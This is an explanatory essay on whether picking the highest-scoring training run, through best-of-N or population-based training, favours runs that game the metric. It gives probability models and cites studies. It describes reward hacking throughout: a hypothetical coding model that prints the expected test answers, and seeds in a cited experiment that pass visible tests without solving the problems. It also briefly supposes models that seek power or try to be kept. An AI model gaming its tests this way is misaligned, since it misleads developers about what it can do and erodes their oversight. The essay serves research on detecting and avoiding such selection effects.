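# Does keeping the best-scoring training run favour runs that game the metric?

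## Picking a run by its score: procedures and terms

Machine-learning developers often train the same system several times and keep the copy that scores highest on a test. Training starts from random numbers and uses the data in random order, so copies with identical code and data can behave differently. Occasionally a copy learns to score well without doing the intended task. That copy can look like the best one, and training more copies raises the chance of getting one like it.

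In a hypothetical case, a team trains ten copies of a coding model and ranks them by how often their programs pass a set of tests that the model can see. Nine copies pass on 55 to 70 per cent of the problems. The tenth passes on 98 per cent because it has learned to find the expected answers in the tests and write programs that print them. If the team used only this ranking, it would release the tenth copy. On tests that no copy has seen, that copy passes on only 5 per cent of the problems, while the other nine score a few points lower than before.

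Each copy in this story is a *run*, one complete training process from initialisation to a final model. The *seed* is the number that fixes a run's random choices. The *selection score* is the measured quantity the team uses to rank runs and keep one, here the pass rate on the visible tests. It stands in for *intended performance*, which is how well the system does what its designers wanted. The team has to estimate intended performance with a measure it did not use for choosing, here the fresh tests. The *score gap* is the selection score minus intended performance, which is 93 points for the tenth run. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, defines the same difference and warns that it depends on the units, so the two quantities need a common scale.

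Printing the answers is an *exploit*, a strategy that raises the selection score without the performance the score is meant to indicate. Exploits are also called reward hacking or specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes the latter as meeting an objective as written while missing the outcome its author wanted. An *exploiting run* is one whose final strategy relies on an exploit, and the *exploit rate*, p, is the share of exploiting runs before selection. In the example, p is 10 per cent. The one selected run is an exploiting run, so the share after selection is 100 per cent, an increase called *enrichment*.

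### Four ways of keeping the best

In the simplest procedure, developers train a model N times, changing only the random seed, and keep the best-scoring run. In practice, they usually also vary training settings, such as the size of each update.

A single run also produces checkpoints, which are copies of its weights saved at intervals, and developers often keep the best-scoring checkpoint instead of the last. Neighbouring checkpoints are similar, so a hundred of them offer much less variety than a hundred runs with different seeds. But if the model learns an exploit partway through a run, selecting by score will favour the checkpoints saved after that point.

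*Best-of-N* means producing N candidates and keeping the one with the highest selection score. The candidates can be whole runs, but the term usually refers to outputs, where a fixed model writes N answers and a scorer picks one. In a post on measuring Goodhart's law, OpenAI reports that WebGPT, its web-browsing question-answerer, did better with best-of-64 than a version trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Drawing 64 answers takes very little compute compared with training 64 models, so selection among outputs is far easier to study than selection among runs, but applying the results to runs requires an argument that they carry over.

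*Population-based training* (PBT) selects among runs during training. Many runs train in parallel, low-scoring runs repeatedly copy the weights and settings of high-scoring ones, and the procedure returns the highest-scoring run at the end. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) calls the copying step "exploit", which is unrelated to exploits in the sense used here.

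### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, remarked that an established statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Neither version explains how the collapse happens, and the effect of picking a run by its score depends a good deal on how it happens.

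*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. Its basic set-up resembles a ranking of runs. Someone has a goal G that they cannot observe and a metric M that they can, and they accept only states of the world in which M reaches a threshold.

In the *regressional* variant, the metric is the goal plus random error. Selecting for a high metric score favours both a high goal value and a lucky error, so the goal value is usually lower than the score suggested. It is still higher than it would have been without selection. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable for any inexact metric. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of rational agents, gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. It rates this variant the easiest to overcome, since a Bayesian estimate can discount the expected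 luck.

In the *extremal* variant, the metric tracks the goal over the ordinary range, but the relation changes outside it. This does not depend on luck. For instance, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds its design limit. Test scores can behave the same way. Among models that pass 40 to 70 per cent of the tests, a higher pass rate usually means the model is better at programming, but close to 100 per cent, models that print the expected answers may outnumber those that compute them.

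*Causal* Goodhart arises when someone intervenes on a system instead of choosing among the outcomes it produces. For example, a teacher who drills pupils in test-taking raises their marks on two tests but weakens the correlation between the two sets of marks. If the teacher alters the marks instead, they no longer reflect learning at all.

The *adversarial* variant requires a second party that has its own aims and acts on the metric, as in the story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

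Ranking finished runs is pure selection and changes nothing inside a run, so under this scheme it can produce only the regressional and extremal variants. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of optimising answers against a learned scorer, classifies as "causal" a case that needs no intervention. In that case, informative answers tend to be long, the scorer learns to reward length, and choosing by the scorer then yields longer answers that are no better. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that an overlooked common cause of this kind, under selection, only makes regressional or extremal error worse. The dispute is mostly about labels, because *Scaling Laws* also expects the case to look like the regressional one in measurements.

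Causal and adversarial effects can still arise during the winning run's own training. For example, a run may learn to delete failing tests during training, and the ranking then keeps that run without having caused the behaviour. An adversarial effect on the ranking itself would require a model to know that developers choose among models and to act so as to be kept. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) judged its models too weak for adversarial strategies. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on which motives training and developers' choices favour, takes the possibility seriously and argues that models that want to be deployed would fail inspection less often than other misbehaving models.

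### Inflated scores, more exploits, worse performance

People who say that selection "Goodharts" a metric may mean any of three outcomes, and each can occur without the next.

Noise can inflate the winner's score. Ten equally able runs, none of which games the metric, will score differently on a finite test, and the top one will be there by luck. This is the *winner's curse*, the tendency of the highest of several noisy measurements to overstate the true value behind it. The developer still gets a good run but overestimates how good it is. Error that affects all candidates equally does even less harm because, as Wahi points out, adding a constant to every score doesn't change the ranking.

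Exploiting runs can make up a larger share of the winners than of all runs. In *HackTrace*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ten seeds of a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, on short Python exercises. The prompt showed one test and hid the rest, and the model was rewarded for passing the visible one, minus a small penalty for long code. At the end of training, seven seeds passed the visible test on 90 to 100 per cent of 60 evaluation problems, but passed all the tests on only one problem in sixty. Two seeds had collapsed and solved nothing. The tenth passed the visible test on 8 per cent of problems and all the tests on none. Jiang and colleagues class it as honest because its score gap is small; they label a run as hacking when the gap exceeds 30 points, without reading the programs. Keeping only the top scorer would raise the share of exploiting runs from 70 to 100 per cent, though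 it would not discard a good run, because there were none.

The third outcome is a fall in intended performance, and the same experiment has a batch where it would have happened. Jiang and colleagues trained another ten seeds with an added penalty on suspected cheating. Here they are, ordered by the visible test:

| Seed | Passes visible test (%) | Passes all tests (%) | Score gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
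| 7 | 91.7 | 6.7 | 85.0 |
| 5 | 68.3 | 35.0 | 33.3 |
| 0 | 55.0 | 38.3 | 16.7 |
| 6 | 55.0 | 45.0 | 10.0 |
| 9 | 51.7 | 26.7 | 25.0 |
| 2 | 46.7 | 36.7 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 46.7 | 38.3 | 8.3 |
| 8 | 45.0 | 35.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 41.7 | 23.3 | 18.3 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A seed drawn at random from this batch passes all the tests on 28.5 per cent of problems, on average, while the seed with the best visible score does so on 6.7 per cent. Jiang and colleagues did not select among their seeds, so this comparison is calculated from their figures. It rests on a single batch of ten, in which one run went badly wrong, and the runner-up meets the threshold for hacking by only three points. The batch shows that choosing the seed with the best visible score can lead to such a fall, but not how often it does.

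Some definitions of reward hacking cover only this third outcome. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start with a proxy that correlates with the true reward under ordinary behaviour. They call it hacking when optimising the proxy lowers the true reward below what that ordinary behaviour achieves. An exploit that leaves true performance unchanged would not qualify, though it would under Wahi's broader usage and the definition of an exploit given above.

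Whether performance falls depends on the kind of error in the score. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a very weak effect when the errors follow a normal distribution, but a negative correlation between score and goal among the top scores when very large errors are common enough. The number of candidates also matters. In Wahi's toy case with five possible outputs, the highest-scoring output is worth only 0.10 and turns up once in 200 draws. A single draw is worth 0.31 on average. Best-of-N raises that average to 0.68 at around eight draws, but with N in the thousands, the bad output nearly always appears and the average falls to 0.10. When Wahi moves the scoring error to the most common output, selection lowers the average from the start.

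### Selecting is not training

In the first batch from *HackTrace*, seven of ten seeds had an apparent exploit before anyone could have ranked them. These came from training, where each gradient update (a small change to the weights in the direction that raises reward) strengthened whatever had passed the visible test. Such updates can push every run towards the same exploit. Selection can only keep an exploit that some run has already found, not create one.

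More runs do explore more behaviours, though. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests that many current models finish reinforcement learning without learning certain high-reward hacks because they never tried them during training. A run with a different seed might have tried one of those hacks.

KL divergence is a common measure of an optimiser's strength. It measures, in nats, how far a procedure shifts a distribution from where it began. For best-of-N, OpenAI gives it as ln N − (N − 1)/N, so keeping the best of ten comes to 1.4 nats. In settings such as summarisation, OpenAI could typically train to about 10 nats before the true objective began to decline, and best-of-N would need about 60,000 candidates to get as far. Choosing among a handful of runs is weak optimisation by this measure, but that alone does not make it safe. Wahi constructs a case in which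 a shift of 0.013 nats opens a wider score gap than a shift of 0.28, because the smaller shift is towards the scoring error.

Much depends on where the selection score comes from. It may be the training reward itself, or close to it, like the visible test in *HackTrace*. In that case, an exploit that training has strengthened also puts the run at the top of the ranking, and choosing by that score adds no new evidence about how well the run does the task.

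The score used to pick a run may be a measure related to the training objective rather than the objective itself. Jaderberg and colleagues train translation models by gradient descent on one objective and select them by BLEU, a score for overlap with human reference translations. They ask only that the two be correlated. A run that exploits the training objective might not score well on the second measure, but selection can then favour runs that exploit that measure's own weaknesses.

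The score may also come from a test that was not used in training. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* describes a hypothetical developer whose training recipes produce a well-behaved model one time in ten, and who has a test that 90 per cent of good models pass and 90 per cent of bad ones fail. If the developer discards every model that fails and trains a new one from another recipe, half the models that pass will be good. If the developer trains against the test instead, the share of good models should stay near one in ten, according to the post, because bad models learn to pass. The first figure follows from Bayes' rule, while the second is, as the post says, a judgement about how training behaves. The Bayes calculation also assumes that the developer accepts any model that passes, whereas developers usually want the highest score they can get.

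Ranking the ten penalised seeds by all the tests would have picked seed 6, which scored 45 per cent. That figure would then be a selection score, and an unbiased estimate of seed 6's ability would need another set of tests. Independence is also a matter of degree. In reply to the post on detectors, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues that ordinary training objectives already contain many proxies for good behaviour, and that very few measures are completely uncorrelated with it.

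## What probability theory predicts for the highest-scoring run

Whether keeping the top scorer helps depends on why some runs score higher than others. If the differences come from ability and luck, the winner of a larger batch is better on average. If a few runs have an exploit that lifts them above the rest, an exploiting run is more likely to win in a larger batch. Simple probability models can quantify both cases and those in between. Their predictions depend on assumed score distributions, so they are a different kind of evidence from curves measured on real systems.

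### Ability plus luck

Suppose all N runs in a batch are honest, meaning that none relies on an exploit. Each run's selection score is its intended performance plus an independent random error. Both parts follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the average run has a performance of 0. A team that tested each run on a small random sample of problems would face roughly this situation.

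If performance and luck have equal variance, a run that scores 2 gets, on average, 1 from performance and 1 from luck. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives the general rule for normal distributions centred on zero, which is that expected performance equals the score multiplied by performance's share of the total variance. If luck has four times the variance of performance, only a fifth of a high score comes from performance on average.

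Let m_N be the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. The sum of two independent standard normals has a standard deviation of √2, so the winner's expected score is √2 × m_N. Half of that, m_N/√2, is intended performance, and the other half is the score gap. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives an exact integral for m_N. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a simpler approximation, (0.2069 ln ln N + 0.942)⁴, which is close enough for any realistic number of runs.

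| Runs (N) | m_N | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected performance | Expected score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

The gap widens as N grows, but the winner improves at the same rate, so a widening gap isn't evidence that selection has begun to do harm. Returns do diminish quickly, and a team needs nearly 600 runs to double the performance it gets from the best of ten.

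*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this winner's curse in decision analysis, where people rank options by their estimated value. In its example, quoted in the forum entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are each worth exactly zero. Their estimates have standard normal errors, and the highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average.

A developer can correct for this by shrinking each score towards the batch average. In the model above, halving every score removes the expected gap. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post about the term's origin, notes that Smith and Winkler use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which uses the spread of the estimates to determine how much to shrink them. If the team has measured all runs equally precisely, shrinking keeps the ranking the same and changes only the forecast of the winning run's quality.

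The assumption that performance and error are independent matters. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) allow them to be correlated but keep both normally distributed. If performance has variance a, error has variance b and their covariance is c, then the expected performance of runs scoring above a high threshold m is approximately m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c). They assume that performance varies more than error, which makes this expression positive, so expected performance rises with the threshold.

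Without that assumption, selecting for high scores can favour worse runs even when performance and error are normally distributed. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the weakest runs tend to have the errors that raise their scores most. The multiplier is −0.25, so a run that scores 4 has an expected performance of −1. Something like this could happen if runs divided a fixed amount of learning between the task and the quirks of the test.

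Even in the harmless case, the score becomes less useful for telling the top runs apart. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* finds that, with normal errors, the correlation between score and goal among the top candidates shrinks towards zero as the group gets smaller, but extremely slowly. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this very weak effect "benign" because performance itself keeps rising. A developer would learn little from the order of the top three of a thousand runs, but all three would probably be good.

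### Exploits that outscore every honest run

Suppose a share p of runs use an exploit, and each of these outscores every run that doesn't, as the tenth copy did in the hypothetical coding team. A run without an exploit scores highest only if none of the N runs uses one, which has probability (1 − p)^N. The highest-scoring run therefore uses an exploit with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N.

To see what happens to performance, leave out luck, so that an honest run's score equals its performance and follows the standard normal distribution. Give exploiting runs a performance of −2, worse than about 98 per cent of honest runs. With p at 2 per cent:

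| Runs (N) | Winner is an exploiting run (%) | Winner's expected performance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −0.04 |
| 8 | 15 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 18 | 0.89 |
| 35 | 51 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 87 | −1.40 |

Expected performance peaks at eight runs. Up to that point, the gain from having more honest runs to choose from outweighs the growing chance of an exploit. With 35 runs, the selected run is expected to be about as good as the average honest run, and with more than that, selecting the top scorer does worse than picking at random. Wahi's toy case with five outputs has the same structure, and with 139 or more draws, its bad output is selected more than half the time.

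Even if exploiting runs perform as well as the average honest run, the winner's expected performance rises to 1.28 at 14 runs and then drops to 0.33 at 100. It drops because an exploiting run displaces the best honest run, which would have performed far above average.

As a rule of thumb, an exploiting run has the highest score half the time once the number of runs, N, reaches about 0.69/p, where p is the exploit rate. This takes 7 runs at an exploit rate of 10 per cent and 693 at 0.1 per cent. When exploits are rare, selection poses little danger to a developer who trains five models but may pose a lot to one who trains hundreds.

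This model is also the worst case for enrichment. The winner can exploit only if at least one run in the batch does, so under any scoring rule, the probability that it does is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is never more than N × p. If one run in a thousand exploits, the best of ten will be an exploiting run at most 1 per cent of the time.

The formula assumes that runs exploit independently, each with the same probability. If that probability varies between tasks, the average rate across tasks does not determine how often winners exploit. Suppose the average is 2 per cent because every seed finds the exploit on one task in fifty and no seed does on the others. Then 2 per cent of winners exploit, however many runs each team trains. Suppose instead that half of all tasks have an exploit rate of 4 per cent and the other half have none. With a hundred runs per task, 49 per cent of winners exploit,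 compared with 87 per cent under a uniform 2 per cent. Selection raises the exploit rate only when seeds trained on the same task differ, and detecting those differences requires repeated training.

### Scores that overlap

An exploit seldom guarantees the highest score, because it may work on some problems and fail on others, and a strong honest run may beat a run that exploits the metric poorly. In a simple example, honest runs score around 0 and exploiting runs around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and p is still 2 per cent.

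Before we know a run's score, the odds that it is exploiting are 2 to 98. Once we know the score s, Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by how much more common that score is among exploiting runs than among honest ones. For these two bell curves the multiplier is e^(2s − 2), so each extra point of score raises the odds by a factor of about 7.4. The last column below again assumes that an honest run's performance equals its score and that an exploiting run's performance is −2.

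| Score | Odds that the run exploits | Expected performance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 1.48 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 8.2 | −1.35 |

A score of 2 is evidence that a run is good, but a score of 4 is evidence against it, so the developer would do best to keep a run that scores about 2 and distrust anything much higher. But the developer would need to know these distributions to do that, and can't infer them from a ranking by score.

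When the scores of exploiting and honest runs overlap, an exploiting run still becomes more likely to score highest as the batch grows, but more slowly. Under these assumptions, an exploiting run scores highest in 13 per cent of batches of ten, 46 per cent of batches of a hundred and 84 per cent of batches of a thousand. If exploiting runs always outscored honest ones, the figures would be 18, 87 and practically 100 per cent.

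Picking the highest-scoring run can favour exploits even if they don't score higher on average. Suppose that exploiting runs also average 0 but vary more, with a standard deviation of 2. The odds that a run exploits are then 0.01 at a score of 0. They rise to 0.3 at a score of 3 and 4.1 at a score of 4, because very few honest runs score that high. Comparing the average scores of exploiting and honest runs would not reveal this.

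Picking the highest-scoring run from a large batch can also favour honest runs. Suppose a crude exploit always scores exactly 1, perhaps because it works on only one common type of problem. That score beats 84 per cent of honest runs, which is often enough to win in a small batch, so the share of exploiting winners rises from 2 per cent for a single run to nearly 5 per cent for five or six. But a large batch almost always contains an honest run that scores above 1, so the share drops to 4 per cent at ten runs, 0.3 per cent at thirty and a negligible level at a hundred.

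So a larger N favours whichever kind of run is relatively more common among the very highest scores. Someone who has looked only at small batches could draw the wrong conclusion about large ones, in either direction. The result depends on how the best exploiting runs compare with the best honest runs, which varies with the test, as it did between the coding team's visible and fresh tests.

### When a few errors are enormous

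Extreme errors are very rare under a normal distribution. An error at least five standard deviations above the mean occurs about once in 3.5 million draws. Some real quantities take extreme values more often. For example, a scoring bug in a game could add a million points to one run's score. A distribution is called heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as x grows.

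Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study scores whose error has such a tail. As in the first model, the score is the true value plus an independent error. They prove that if the error is heavy-tailed and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected true value of outcomes scoring above a threshold t approaches the overall average as t rises. In the limit, selecting by score does no better than picking at random, a result they call catastrophic Goodhart.

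A run could reach a very high score through extraordinary ability, a combination of high ability and a large error, or a gigantic error alone. If ability and error are normally distributed, the combination is by far the most likely route, because two moderately unlikely values are more probable together than one extremely unlikely value. If the error is heavy-tailed, a single gigantic error is the most likely route. The winner's score then depends little on its ability, so its ability looks like that of any other run.

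Numbers make the contrast plain. Let performance be standard normal, and let the error follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a heavy-tailed curve that Kwa and colleagues also use for an illustration. Its variance is 3. The table compares it with a normal error of the same variance:

| Score | Expected performance, normal error | Expected performance, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
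| 3 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.41 |

At a score of 30, the heavy-tailed figure has fallen to 0.13. With the heavy-tailed error, about one run in 900 scores above 10, so a batch of a thousand will usually contain one. Moderate selection still helps with this error, and at a score of 3 it helps slightly more than with the normal error. Problems begin only at higher scores.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that expected true value grows without limit as the threshold rises, provided that true value has no upper limit and the error is independent of it and has a light enough tail, as a normal error does. Expected true value can also level off, a case between these two results. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* gives an example in which true value is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential. Once the score exceeds 1, a higher score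 gives no further information about true value. If the average error is 1, expected true value levels off at 0.58, only slightly above the 0.5 expected from a random candidate.

In all these results, the worst outcome is "no better than random". Selection can do worse than that only if large errors fall mainly on poor performers, as they did with the exploits that had a performance of −2. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a heavy-tailed example in which the goal averages 1, cannot go below 0, and tends to be lower when errors are larger. Selecting for a high score then drives the goal towards 0. With one choice of parameters (b = 3, η = 1), candidates scoring above 20 have an expected goal of about 0.0025.

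When error depends on true value, selecting for high scores can stop raising true value even if the errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues sketch a case in which true value is standard normal and the error averages zero at every level of true value. Candidates with true values between −1 and 1 have errors with a variance of 4, and all others are scored exactly. A score of 8 then almost always belongs to a middling candidate with a large error, because a true value of 8 is much rarer. Kwa and colleagues say the expected true value approaches 0 as the score rises. The limit works out to 1 instead, because candidates near the top of the error-prone range need slightly smaller errors to reach a high score. With either limit, the expected true value approaches a level that many unselected candidates exceed.

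Kwa and colleagues tested whether real scoring errors are heavy-tailed by examining two reward models, which are networks that score text as a stand-in for human judgement. They used each model to score 30,000 random strings, and also used the larger one to score 16,000 texts that a chat model had written. Most of the resulting distributions looked roughly normal, and one was ambiguous. This is mild evidence for light tails in scores of text, but it is not direct evidence about scores of whole training runs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that true performance declined under strong optimisation. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that light-tailed errors cannot produce this decline if they are independent of true value, and suspect that the two are not independent in practice.

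Which model fits best depends partly on the type of score. A pass rate cannot exceed 100 per cent, so it has no heavy tail in the strict sense, and the two-group models of honest and exploiting runs describe it better. Game points and trading profits have no such ceiling. A developer could impose one by clipping large values, but Kwa and colleagues point out that this causes problems when the large values are real. For example, clipped rewards would give a trading system no incentive to avoid a huge loss.

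*On Goodhart's law* gives a rough limit on how selective one should be when errors follow a power law, a common type of heavy tail. If score and goal have a correlation of 0.9 across all candidates, one should keep at least the top 49 per cent. Keeping only the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. This limit seems too strict for choosing which run to keep, because it marks the point at which score and goal may stop being positively correlated among the top candidates, while a developer cares about how good the winner is. In the example with the Student's t error, the correlation is only 0.5, so the limit would rule out selection altogether, yet a run that scores 3 is clearly better than average.

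### How far best-of-N can shift the outcome

OpenAI's formula for the KL divergence of best-of-N, ln N − (N − 1)/N, follows from how runs rank against each other. Each possible run has a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the fraction of runs it outscores. Unselected runs are spread evenly over these ranks, while the rank of the best of N runs has density N × u^(N − 1). Averaging the logarithm of that density over winners gives the formula.

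*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that the formula is only an upper bound on the divergence. Its counterexample is a model that gives one of two answers with equal probability, one better than the other. As N grows, best-of-N returns the better answer nearly every time, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2 (about 0.69), while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when no outcome is likely to occur twice, as is normally the case for whole training runs.

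The bound rises from 1.4 nats for ten runs to 3.6 for a hundred and 5.9 for a thousand, but it does not show whether selection favours better runs. With a hundred runs, the winner's expected performance is 1.77 in the model with ability and luck, and −1.40 in the model where exploits always win. Beirami and colleagues also show that the winner's chance of beating a fresh candidate on the selection score is at most N/(N + 1), but a winner that exploits the metric can achieve this as easily as one that does not.

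Wahi uses the divergence to limit how much the score gap can change. If the score and the true reward both lie between 0 and 1, the expected gap can change by at most 2√(d/2), where d is the divergence. For best-of-N, this limit exceeds 2 when there are twenty or more runs. The gap can never change by more than 2, so the limit provides no information at that point.

With a heavy-tailed score, a small divergence does not guarantee that a higher average score reflects real improvement either. Kwa and colleagues prove that making a very high score slightly more common can then raise the average to any level while shifting the distribution by arbitrarily few nats. Extreme values are already frequent enough under a heavy tail that this adds almost no divergence, and the whole increase may consist of error. Best-of-N does not shift the distribution in this way.

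The density in the derivation never exceeds N, so picking the best of N runs can make any kind of run at most N times as common among winners as among all runs. This is the N × p limit again, and it is more useful than the divergence to a developer with a rough idea of the exploit rate.

### Selection needs variation

These models are special cases of a broader argument that a process which keeps whatever scores well will produce systems suited to scoring well. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* sets out the premises. It describes cognitive patterns, which are roughly motivations or habits of thought inside a model that influence what the model does. The model's actions affect whether training and the developers' choices preserve these patterns. Patterns that lead to actions that tend to preserve them should therefore have more influence in the deployed model.

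The argument applies to a ranking of runs only if the runs differ in their strategies, those differences affect the score, and the developer deploys the highest-scoring run. If all three conditions hold, high-scoring strategies make up a larger share of selected runs than of all runs, as in the formulas above.

The conclusion applies to behaviour on the scored tasks, and much less to motives. The behavioral selection model lists several motives that would produce the same behaviour during training. One system might want reward or selection for its own sake. Another might have a long-term goal and cooperate with training to gain power later, and a third might have a set of narrow drives that happened to score well in training. All three would use an available exploit. If two kinds of run have the same distribution of scores, ranking by score leaves the ratio between them unchanged, however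 large N is. The share of power-seeking runs could still rise, but only along with the share of runs with any other motive that earns the same scores.

Critics of selection arguments, including proponents of shard theory, object that these arguments ignore which strategies training can reach. Shard theory explains an agent's values by the behaviour that training reinforced. One of the critics' analogies is that wolves with sniper rifles would have a huge advantage over unarmed wolves but will not evolve, because no series of mutations leads from a wolf to a wolf with a rifle. Similarly, training updates a model only on what it has tried, so a high-scoring exploit that no run finds has no effect.

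The objection is correct, and the formula 1 − (1 − p)^N accounts for it. If p is zero, the probability that the highest-scoring run games the metric is zero for every N.

The harder cases are those where p is small but not zero. The critics describe a glitch in a strategy game that gives an enormous reward after 300 precise actions in a row. If a model gets each action right nine times in ten, a single attempt has about a 2 in 100 trillion chance of success. A run with a billion attempts has a chance of about 2 in 100,000 of triggering the glitch, and even with a hundred such runs the chance is only 0.2 per cent, so this exploit can safely be ignored when considering the effect of selection. Practically every run will find an exploit that takes three actions instead of 300, so training spreads it rather than the ranking.

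Selection among runs therefore matters most for exploits that some seeds find and others miss. The critics accept a similar point, that if a trait visibly varies within a population, one can predict the effect of selection without knowing the mechanism behind the trait. Training a dozen seeds and inspecting them is a direct way to check for such variation.

They also argue that choosing among a dozen seeds applies too little selection to shape a system, since it provides less than four bits of information (the base-2 logarithm of 12 is 3.6). This seems right for complex traits, because four bits are too few to specify a 300-step strategy or an elaborate motive. But they are enough to choose between strategies that training has already produced. If 10 per cent of seeds have a working exploit that outscores everything else, the best of twelve is an exploiting run 72 per cent of the time. The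 probability falls to 22 per cent if 2 per cent of seeds have such an exploit, and to about 1 in 80,000 if one in a million do.

The argument therefore depends on the size of p, which varies with the model, task and training recipe. It can rise when a more capable model explores more, or when training lasts longer. It is also hard to estimate from small samples. A developer who has inspected ten runs and found no exploit can rule out only values of p above 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

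## How population-based training copies high-scoring strategies

Best-of-N formulas assume that runs train separately and that the developer ranks them once, at the end. Population-based training (PBT) ranks them many times during training, each time overwriting some low scorers with copies of high scorers. An exploit that one run finds can therefore spread to all of them, leaving the developer no run without the exploit to use instead.

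### The algorithm step by step

Jaderberg and colleagues start with a population of runs, which they call workers. Each worker has its own random weights and its own settings, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each training update. Every worker then repeats the same cycle:

1. *Train.* The worker updates its weights by gradient descent for a number of steps.
2. *Evaluate.* It measures its current selection score.
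3. *Copy.* It compares its score with the scores of other workers. If it is doing badly, it discards its own weights and settings and takes those of a better worker.
4. *Explore.* A worker that has just copied changes the copied settings slightly, for example by multiplying each of them by 1.2 or 0.8. It leaves the copied weights alone.

Each worker makes its comparison once it has trained for long enough since the last one, so the workers don't have to wait for each other. Translation models made comparisons every 2,000 steps out of 400,000 and image generators every 5,000 out of a million, so each worker had 200 chances to copy.

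The paper tests several rules for the copying step. Under *truncation selection*, a worker in the bottom 20 per cent copies a random member of the top 20 per cent. Under *binary tournament*, each worker picks another at random and copies it if the other's score is higher. A third rule works the same way, but the worker copies only if the difference in scores also passes a statistical test.

The strategies PBT spreads depend on the score in step 2. For game-playing agents, that score is the training reward averaged over the last ten episodes, so selection favours the same exploits that training does.

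For image generators, Jaderberg and colleagues selected by one version of the Inception score, which uses a classifier to rate generated images, and reported another version that uses a different classifier. PBT with truncation selection raised the first from 6.38 to 6.80 and the second from 6.45 to 6.89, so the whole gain carried over. In translation, PBT raised BLEU by 0.52 points on the validation sentences used for selection and by 0.35 on a test set. These gains are clearly more than luck on the selection data. But each comparison uses two versions of the same metric, so an exploit that works on Inception scores or BLEU in general would raise both.

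### How quickly an exploit fills the population

Suppose 40 workers train under truncation selection, and one of them finds an exploit that outscores everything else. In the next round, each of the bottom eight workers has a one in eight chance of copying it. On average one of them does, so two of the top eight workers now use the exploit. About two more workers then copy it in the following round. Once exploiting workers fill the top eight, all of the bottom eight copy one of them.

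The table shows the typical number of exploiting workers after each round, assuming that the exploit keeps its lead and that all workers compare scores at the same time.

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation selection | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 | 40 | 40 |
| Binary tournament | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 14 | 23 | 33 | 39 | 40 |

Chance affects how quickly the exploit spreads. With truncation selection, it takes over the whole population by the seventh round in about half of cases and by the eighth in about 80 per cent. It can't die out, because truncation never overwrites a top scorer. In a 200-round training process, the takeover takes about 4 per cent of the rounds.

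Real takeovers are probably slower than the arithmetic implies, because it gives one strategy a permanent and obvious lead, whereas in practice leads are often small and pass from one strategy to another. Jaderberg and colleagues drew family trees for one population of image generators and one of Atari-playing agents. In both, every final worker descended from a single initial worker, but large groups with other ancestors survived for a long time first.

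The same trees show that some strategy will take over whether or not any worker has found an exploit. An exploit that makes no difference to the score is no more likely than any other trait to belong to the winning line. If it does, every worker ends up with it, because copying transfers all of a worker's weights, and with them any behaviour that had nothing to do with its success.

### Compared with a single choice at the end

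If the developer had trained the 40 runs separately and kept the best-scoring one, that run would also have exploited the metric, since the exploit outscores everything else. But the other 39 would not have used the exploit, and a developer who discovered it could use the best of them instead. After PBT, the only versions without the exploit are old, partly trained checkpoints, if anyone saved them.

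PBT also devotes far more training to the exploit. If the exploit appears with a hundred rounds left, separate training continues it in one run for those hundred rounds, whereas the exploiting workers in PBT train for more than 3,800 rounds in total. No single model trains for longer than it otherwise would, because each copy continues from the point the original had reached. But PBT tries dozens of variants of the exploit and keeps copying the ones that score best.

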